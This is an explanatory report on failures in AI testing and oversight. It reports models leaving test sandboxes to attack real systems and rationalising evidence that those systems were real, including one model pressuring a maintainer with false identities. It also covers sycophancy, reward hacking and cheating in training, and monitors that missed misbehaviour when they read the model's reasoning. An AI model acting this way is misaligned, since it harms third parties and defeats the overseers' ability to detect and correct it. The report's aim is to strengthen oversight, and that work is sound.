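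By September, Anthropic thought its claim about Claude's beliefs had been too strong because it was "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had since tested those beliefs, most thoroughly for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each output from the incident without the preceding steps. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly read new evidence that way in only 1% of its actions during the incident. The model could recognise a real system, but while pursuing the task it nearly always explained the signs away or ignored the question of whether the system was real.

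The researchers also altered the evidence in the transcript and restarted the model from different points, including one just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software. Stronger signs of a real system raised the share of restarts in which the model admitted that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of restarts either way. If a sincere belief in the simulation had been driving its behaviour, weakening that belief should have changed the behaviour. Telling the model outright that the machine was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the software by its original route, although in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

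Results for the other models were more mixed. Opus 4.7 had worked out that its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The internal research model had stopped by itself, which Anthropic cited in July as a reason for cautious optimism. But in most restarts that model carried on attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

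Models graded most of these results, and Anthropic is more confident in the comparisons than in the exact percentages. The comparisons are enough to undermine the July judgement. Anthropic now says the models in the incidents showed both biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if Irregular's environment had been isolated as intended.

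The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. This explains well how the models got online but doesn't address what they did there.

How an incident is classified affects who has to act. Irregular and Anthropic could each address an operational failure, but only Anthropic can retrain a model whose reasoning justifies continuing an attack. A developer that has to classify its own incident within a week has a reason to prefer the explanation that involves a contractor. However, Anthropic reversed its own classification and published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the new one.

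Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted any of this. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and had no solution within its permitted scope. It has since built one, with an AI auditor simulating the environment. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises all three figures. Also, the models that thought they were in a simulation were right this time. The newer models are clearly better on this test, but a rate of about one in three means developers can't yet rely on the model to notice when somebody has left the network open.

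### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular published its own account in August, after OpenAI and Meta had come forward, focusing on the test with the clashing name. Its engineers normally check that a name they choose doesn't belong to a real company or website, but the real site was little known and their first review missed it. The models' instructions included the simulated target's internal addresses, and the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

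Irregular also argues that monitoring such tests is unusually hard because the models are supposed to be attacking something, so ordinary security tools flag nearly everything they do. This makes it hard to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one, but it is a weaker excuse for missing an internet connection. On a network that should have no outside access, any successful connection to a public address is a fault, whatever the model is using it for. Setting up an alarm for such connections would only require also knowing whether the test was meant to have internet access, which Irregular and Anthropic had failed to establish.

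Security experts criticised the post when it appeared. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that Irregular treats all the disclosures as one underlying issue but then refers to "many different incidents by multiple organizations". He also noticed that the post offers several explanations for the name clash, including human oversight, a website too obscure to find, and the possibility that somebody registered a matching address after the test was created. The difference matters because Irregular's promise to recheck names before each run would mainly help with the last of these.

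Woodward's most useful objection for assigning responsibility is that the post has no dates, no named owners for the fixes and no criteria outsiders could use to check them. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec added that monitoring such tests was essentially Irregular's job. The post does state that the affected third parties were notified, so The Record seems mistaken in complaining that Irregular didn't say whether they had been.

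Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic's July report describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three incidents. Choosing better names would have prevented the attack on the company with the matching name, but it would not have protected the systems that installed Mythos 5's software or the company that the research model found by scanning.

The post's timing is also hard to reconcile with later events. Irregular said it had waited until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, but Google had known about its three cases since July and had not commented. Earlier in August, Irregular had declined to say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. A contractor may owe its customers confidentiality, but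 nobody outside could count the incidents because Irregular wouldn't give a total and each developer could speak only for itself.

The clients described responsibility differently. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement Willison quotes. OpenAI also attributed the access to the testing environment, but promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access, monitoring and incident reporting. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" and listed checks it could have made itself.

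Anthropic's position is the most useful of the three for preventing a repeat, because a client that blames its contractor has no reason to test the next environment. American legislators took a similar view in a letter to Meta (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026), which questioned the company's own safeguards, including how it authorises reduced protections during evaluations. Irregular can test a model without its filters only if the developer supplies it that way.

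### What Anthropic now requires of its partners

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them once new rules were in place. The rules apply to every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic follows them internally too. Each corresponds to something that went wrong:

| Requirement | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Isolate the test environment, allow no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation | The network was open and nobody had tested it |
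| Have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close human supervision | No one had searched for exits before the real runs |
| Confirm that each challenge is solvable | Two models turned to the internet when they couldn't reach their simulated target |
| State in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in and out of scope | The prompts set no limits on where to look |
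| Word these limits as instructions, and not as claims about the environment | "No internet access" was false, and it encouraged the models to take real systems for simulated ones |
| Monitor reasoning, actions and network traffic live, alert a human and end any run that leaves its scope | Intrusions continued for hours and stayed unknown for months |

The rule about wording is a small change that makes the handoff between the prompt's author and the network's owner less fragile. "You do not have internet access" becomes false as soon as somebody opens the network, and the prompt's author may never find out. "You should not access the internet" remains a valid instruction whatever the state of the network, so the author no longer has to know what the network's owner has done.

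Instructions don't always keep a model in scope, though. Anthropic took transcripts near the points where Mythos 5 did harm and inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. Its original run had almost 1,900 steps. A limit stated at the start might work better than one added after the model has chosen a harmful course, and Anthropic thinks clearer prompts would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Even so, evaluators can't rely on a sentence in the prompt alone to keep a model in scope for 34 hours.

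Monitoring can fail in a similar way. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, a Claude model that reads transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. By contrast, the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because that model had put its realisation into words. A partner would therefore benefit from running the monitor both with and without the model's reasoning. Anthropic reports that its newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, catch these behaviours reliably.

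The requirements omit checking the names of fictional targets, which Irregular has promised to do. They also require someone to verify the network before every evaluation, but leave unclear whether that is the developer or the partner. If each assumes the other has done it, the new rule will fail as the old arrangement did. A signed record of the network test, sent to the developer before the first run, would show who checked and when.

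### The UK AI Security Institute: internet access by design

In the last week of July, while Anthropic was reviewing its transcripts, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered an incident of its own. This time the models' internet access was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had provided it so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities.

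AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 runs in all. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

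AISI was responsible for the prompt, the network and the monitoring, so no other organisation could have misread its setup. Its mistake was to keep allowing unrestricted internet access, which had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models. AISI admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Willison was surprised that the network had no restrictions at all and, because the filters were off too, thought the attacks were entirely to be expected. AISI responds that leaving the network open and the filters off were both common practice in testing advanced models. That is probably true, and it suggests that other evaluators had not re-examined the decision about internet access either.

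The prompts were also faulty. According to OpenAI, they named the networks the models could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the models could use the internet. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also made the task appear impossible to the model within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because models also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions.

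An effective cross-check between teams caught the problem at AISI. On the morning of 28 July, general monitoring by the Security Team, which was separate from the evaluation team, picked up data leaving a test machine through a service that disguises where traffic comes from. The Security Team alerted the evaluation team, which began reading the model's activity within minutes. Within an hour, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

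It also came about three days after the out-of-scope activity started on 25 July. Nobody was running a monitor that compared the models' actions with the limits of the test. The Security Team's tools were set up to detect unusual traffic in general, so a model that had used only ordinary connections might have continued undetected for longer.

Reading a few transcripts would have helped far more here than at Irregular. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, so a random sample of ten transcripts would have had about a 93% chance of including at least one of the nine. A sample of 1,400 of Anthropic's transcripts would have had a 6% chance of including an out-of-bounds run. The two tests differed in too many ways for us to learn much about the models by comparing these rates, but the rates do affect which check is worth using. Spot checks suit a problem that occurs in one run in five,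 while one that occurs in one run in 20,000 needs an automatic alarm or a closed network.

Open internet access also let earlier runs affect later ones. One model left public messages, accounts and other material that later models found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's model had left in public. AISI could give each run a fresh copy of the simulated network but couldn't reset the internet, so some later runs started with help from earlier ones. This is a problem for the measurements as well as for safety.

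AISI published its findings on 4 August, a week after the alert, including the models' names and the number of runs and incidents. OpenAI had learned of its model's involvement only the day before. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. AISI also plans an outside review by METR. It is adding live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope, finer controls on network traffic, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Evaluations no longer have internet access by default, and staff must justify it for each one.

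Some tests will still need internet access, since real attackers use the internet and tests on a sealed network may understate what a model can do. Anthropic's partner rules allow such tests of its unreleased models, but Anthropic and the evaluator must first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

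## Warnings that were raised and set aside: OpenAI's GPT-4o update and Anthropic's training tasks

At AISI, a warning from the Security Team ended every run within an hour, but organizations don't always act on warnings. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought something was wrong with an update to ChatGPT, and OpenAI released it anyway. In 2026, Anthropic found that its reviewers had been dismissing correct warnings about the tasks it used to train Claude.

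### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI tests many small changes to the training process separately, then combines them in one model. During training, several reward signals rate the model's responses, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that rate highly. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

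The combined model then went through OpenAI's checks before launch:

| Check | What it covers | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users | No obstacle to launch |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model feels to use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
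| A/B test | Reactions of a small group of users | Users liked it |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Excessive agreement and flattery | No such test in the launch process |

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it before launch. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

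The A/B test was also a poor substitute, because it measured almost the same thing as the new reward signal. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and users' approval had also helped to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would be expected to pass. The expert testers were the only people in the process judging the model by a different standard.

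### Who decided, and what they had been told

OpenAI writes that "we" decided to launch because of positive signals from users and that this was the wrong call, but it doesn't name a person or team. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but they don't identify who made the final decision either.

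Their report also makes the warning sound more specific than OpenAI's account does. OpenAI called the new version HH internally. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had found HH too inclined to keep conversations going and to give praise. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some were more worried about tone and style.

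Both versions could be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but passed on only a general unease. In that case, the people deciding on release never received the warning's most useful detail. It is easy to dismiss a complaint that the model is "slightly off" by citing a favourable statistic, and hard to know what to test, but "too flattering" can be checked by giving the old and new versions a few dozen bad ideas and counting how often each one approves. After the launch, a user jokingly asked ChatGPT about a café that would serve soggy cereal, and it answered that the idea "has potential".

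The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. OpenAI did not disclose in its accounts how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. If such unease was common, another vague complaint was weak evidence of a problem. But the update was an optional improvement to a working product, so a week's delay to investigate would have done OpenAI little harm.

### Five days live, and a partial repair

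OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the update for about five days, and everyone had it for roughly three before the rollback started. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, published that week.

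In that first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and left out the testers' warning, which it disclosed only in the longer account of 2 May. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had criticised the first account as thin. In *10 posts tagged “postmortem”*, he welcomed the second and thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests override the testers' warning. Better training would have been enough if only the reward signals had been at fault, but people had noticed the problem before launch, so OpenAI also had to change how it made the launch decision.

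OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for stopping one. Previously, it had used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It also committed to stopping launches based on testers' impressions, even if the A/B test looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, planned an optional trial phase for volunteers, and said it would announce small updates along with their known limitations. The new rules give testers' impressions formal weight, but OpenAI didn't say who must respond to them or who may overrule them.

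Reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries gives reason to doubt that OpenAI had stopped putting measured improvements ahead of known problems with a model's behaviour. GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was itself too sycophantic, but the company kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. This time, though, OpenAI had discussed the problem openly, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. A less validating default model, GPT-5, followed in August. By October Turley was telling staff that it wasn't connecting with users, and a memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A rule that lets testers block a launch is hardest to apply when a company is under pressure to increase use.

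### Complaints that the evaluations didn't confirm

OpenAI finally acted on a warning from its users, and Anthropic has relied on its users in a similar way. Between August and early September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Claude intermittently made its answers worse. Users noticed, but Anthropic's evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation", according to the company's account, as quoted by Willison. One reason was that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a bad response partway through a task may not change the final score.

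Privacy controls made the complaints harder to investigate. Anthropic's engineers had limited access to users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the exchanges that had gone wrong. Anthropic also runs Claude on three kinds of chip, each needing its own adjustments, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the other two. The company had found the causes and put mitigations in place by 12 September, according to *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident.

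Something similar happened the following spring with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Why checks missed the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Tests showed only a slight loss of quality, which Anthropic accepted for speed |
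| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | The bug appeared only after an hour's idleness, and two unrelated experiments hid it |
| A prompt limiting the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | The evaluations used before release showed no loss; a broader set later showed a 3% drop |

The second change was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but it did so on every later turn. ARC Prize's standard harness had deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning in a similar way, though by design. Anthropic's faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by the company's own staff.

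Anthropic started looking into the complaints in early March, but each change affected different users on different dates, and at first the company couldn't distinguish the reports from the normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic says the specific, reproducible examples people sent made the fixes possible. It now wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public, and it runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

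### When flags outran the reviewers

Anthropic's other source of warnings was automated. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model tasks and rewards it according to the results. Like a test task, a training task has an author, an environment and a grader, whose score becomes the reward. The same faults that make a test score wrong can therefore occur in training, where they can teach the model to cheat.

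Anthropic caught two problems while monitoring a training run in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, the model in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also collecting a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks responsible and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

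By spring, teams were producing new training environments faster than Anthropic could vet them. Software reviewed every environment, but a person had to rule on each flag, and faults began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. In some cases the reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic hasn't said how many flags the reviewers wrongly dismissed, or whether they belonged to the teams that had built the environments.

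Several misconfigurations also let the grading code see the model's private reasoning. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise that reasoning, because doing so may teach a model to hide what it is really thinking. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, in computer use, office work and a small set of science and technical tasks. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

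*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, offers an explanation that it labels as speculation. Many groups were probably building environments in parallel, any of them could make this mistake, and nobody was directly responsible for making sure that none had. That would be an accountability gap in the strict sense. Redwood estimates that reading 100 random examples of what the grader received would probably have exposed the problem. At a rate of 8%, a sample of that size would contain no faulty episodes only about once in 4,000 tries. But the person reading it would have to know that the grader should not see the model's reasoning. Redwood also suggests an automatic check, changing only the reasoning in a recorded run to see whether the reward changes.

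In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and introduced a shared specification for environments and rewards, including safeguards against exposing the model's reasoning. During the freeze, owners tested and repaired their environments, and the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It reinstated the flagged environments only after repairs. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to be certified again before it could enter another training run.

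The freeze was expensive and addressed both the backlog and the missing common standard, but it doesn't seem to have resolved the problem of leaked reasoning. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes figures that Anthropic published in August. They put the leaks at 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview, perhaps counted differently from the earlier 8%, and 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic added that it had believed almost all the leaks were gone before it found more.

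To test how much flawed tasks can matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems, while the same model before this training did nothing as severe. The experiment used a far higher concentration of flawed tasks than normal training would, so it indicates the direction of the effect but not its size in normal training. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to its 2026 security-test incidents, although it later found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in the worst one.

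### Why a careful reviewer dismisses good warnings

A reviewer can dismiss real faults without being lazy or careless. Suppose a company has 1,000 training tasks, of which 5% are flawed. Its monitor catches 90% of the flawed tasks and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed tasks | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Sound tasks | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

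Only 45 of the monitor's 140 flags (32%) are correct. Although the monitor seems accurate, its false alarms outnumber its correct flags because there are far more sound tasks than flawed ones. A reviewer who assumes that every flag is a false alarm will be right about two times in three.

Now suppose the reviewer examines each flag and dismisses 85 of the 95 false alarms, but also 15 of the 45 real faults. Of the reviewer's 100 dismissals, 85 are right. Yet 20 flawed tasks remain in training, 15 that the reviewer dismissed and 5 that the monitor missed. The daily work doesn't reveal this, because a wrongly dismissed flag looks the same as a rightly dismissed one until somebody examines the task again.

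The 90% is realistic. When Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on a set of known reward hacks, that part detected about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. One of the hacks it missed was a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. The other two numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If 10% of the tasks were flawed, half the flags would be correct, but that share would fall to 8% if only 1% of the tasks were flawed. So as a company repairs its tasks, a smaller share of its monitor's flags will be correct, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

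Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few faults. If a monitor caught all 50 flawed tasks but still wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones, 34% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 45 but wrongly flagged only 2% of the sound ones, 70% of its flags would be correct, and the reviewer would have 64 flags to examine instead of 140. These figures support Anthropic's plan to work with environment owners to make its flags more precise.

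### Who should have to prove a flag wrong

If a flag is more likely to be wrong than right, it may seem fair to keep the task until someone proves the fault. That ignores the difference in cost between the two possible mistakes. Withholding a sound task means training on 999 tasks instead of 1,000 until somebody clears it. Keeping a flawed one may teach the model a habit that is hard to remove. In the example, withholding every flagged task is the better policy if a flawed task does more than about twice as much harm as the loss of a sound one:

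95 false alarms ÷ 45 real faults ≈ 2.1

Most training tasks seem able to meet that condition easily, so the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to keep the task. Anthropic adopted this rule during the freeze, when it kept flagged environments out until their owners had fixed them, and it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

A strict rule could end up widely ignored if the monitor is imprecise. If clearing a flag takes a day's work, 140 flags will occupy one person for more than half a year, and teams waiting for their tasks will press for exceptions. The standard of proof should therefore be one the task's owner can meet quickly, such as running the suspected shortcut and showing that it earns no reward. The owner knows the task best and can supply this evidence, but also wants the task back in training, so someone else should accept or reject it.

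The same reasoning applies to a launch, although a delay there affects a whole product. OpenAI's testers couldn't prove that HH would be harmful, and under the old process the company gave the metrics more weight than their doubts. If the burden of proof had been on those who wanted to launch, they would have needed evidence that addressed the testers' complaint. The A/B result didn't address it, because people can enjoy flattery that doesn't benefit them.

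Dismissals also need a cross-check. If reviewers recorded their name and a written reason for each one, a second person could re-examine a random 20 of the 100 in the example and would find three wrong ones on average. This would take a few days at most, and the company could then estimate how many real faults its reviewers were sending back into training.

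## An outside reviewer of a developer's safety case: METR and Anthropic

Since 2025, METR has been reviewing Anthropic's arguments that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Checking such a claim takes far more work than rechecking a sample of dismissed flags.

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic publishes its safety cases as risk reports. A system card mostly gives test results, while a risk report is meant to draw an overall conclusion from them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims about misalignment risk. It claims, for example, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the company's safeguards are likely to mitigate several kinds of harm, and that the company has considered the right threats. The conclusion depends on how the claims combine, so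 somebody has to judge the reasoning as well as the facts.

### Testing a model and reviewing an argument

Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it through the API on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before. It also misread some subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. METR's own tests weren't hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do, so METR also relied on past trends and a little information from Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5 probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks.

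A reviewer starts from facts the developer has produced and asks whether the report describes them accurately, whether they support the claim, and what is missing. The reviewer can examine matters that a tester with API access never sees, such as how the company trained the model and how it monitors the model's work inside the company. But if the reviewer reads only results, any faults in the tasks, harnesses and graders behind them will also affect the review. METR's own tests can be wrong too, as its correction to the time horizons showed, but METR had everything it needed to find and fix that mistake.

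Anthropic first tried this kind of review in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the exercise as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an outside one, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The company gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could judge what the redactions kept from the public.

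### March: the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

By sabotage, Anthropic means autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6 considers eight ways this could happen, including deliberately poor work on safety research, backdoors in code, poisoned training data for later models, and interference with decisions in governments. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, a small team read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, then put more than two dozen questions to the company. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its verdicts on the four general claims behind that conclusion were more mixed:

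| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | A weakness METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Agrees | Opus 4.6 may differ too much from Opus 4.5 for the older model's behaviour to be reassuring |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agrees | The report never says how much misbehaviour would count as evidence |
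| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | The model may recognise that the test scenarios are artificial |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Agrees | Nobody had measured hidden reasoning directly with full elicitation |

The doubt about the third claim affected other parts of the case. For three of the eight routes to sabotage, the case relied on the alignment assessment to show that the model was not inclined to take them, and METR only "mostly" agreed that these three carried little risk.

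Some of METR's doubts came from its own tests. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and different ways of detecting cheating for the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR reasoned that if Anthropic's assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, it might have missed other kinds.

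METR's other main objection was that the risk report had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 couldn't do. Anthropic relied mostly on a staff survey in which none of 16 people thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. According to the system card, three of the 16 had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. Also, following up only with people who said yes can lower the number of yeses but can't raise it. Anyone who read only the risk report would have seen 0 of 16 and had no reason to suspect that the first count was 5.

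Anthropic disclosed other problems to METR only in private correspondence. It said that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological flaws, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught faults in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic also said that a scan of its training environments for incentives to seek power had failed on 4% of them, although a basic human review found those no more worrying than the rest.

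Anthropic redacted five passages from the public report, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for the fifth. METR broadly accepted the redactions and said they had little influence on its conclusions, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. METR assessed only the redactions, not whether the report should also have included facts that Anthropic had shared only in correspondence, such as the SHADE-Arena problems. Readers learned about those from METR's review.

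Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. One significant objection was that the argument about training dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, although earlier stages of training could also produce misaligned goals. The other was that the report didn't make clear which abilities a model would need for sabotage. By my count, METR's second review still had six significant objections.

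One concerned a sentence in the 2025 report stating that the argument depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale. METR wanted the sentence restored because another company's safeguards might be weaker than Anthropic's.

METR published its reviews of both versions and recommends the first, which covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. This is useful because a review of the corrected version alone would make the company's checking look better than it was.

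METR also wrote that its confidence depended partly on the public having used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. No reviewer could have had that evidence before the launch. This evidence was also weaker than it seemed, because Anthropic had not yet discovered the January break-in by an early version of the same model. The break-in happened in testing, so METR's statement about public use was still correct, but a lack of known incidents means little if nobody has searched for them.

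### May: a conclusion accepted on other evidence

The next review, published on 8 May, covered the claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic again supplied non-public material, and METR could also use some of what it had learned in March.

This time METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The argument relied on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse answer options and questionable framing. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a no. A larger gap was that the argument considered the danger of fully automated AI research but not of AI that greatly speeds up human researchers.

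METR agreed that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do this kind of research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of those fields. METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned revisions. Its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the support for the conclusion inadequate.

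METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but Anthropic's argument for it had failed, and METR's replacement evidence applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. When METR tested Mythos 5 a month later, METR's hardest tasks could no longer set an upper limit. A sound argument from Anthropic might have carried over to the new model with fresh data.

### October: examples the public couldn't see

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a smaller exercise. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions.

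METR's reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A low rating is weak evidence of low risk if the same methods would also have given a dangerous model a low rating.

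Two parties can agree that today's risk is low and still expect very different things from the next model. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, is misaligned, and gets past the safeguards. With invented figures, a developer and a reviewer might estimate:

| | Capable | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, current model | 2% | 10% | 20% | 0.04% |
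| Reviewer, current model | 2% | 50% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Developer, next model | 50% | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| Reviewer, next model | 50% | 50% | 60% | 15% |

METR and Anthropic both put the current risk below 1%, but otherwise they agree only about the model's ability. Their disagreements will become important as soon as a more capable model arrives. Because their agreement about risk rests on the model's limited abilities, it will expire sooner than one based on good safeguards would.

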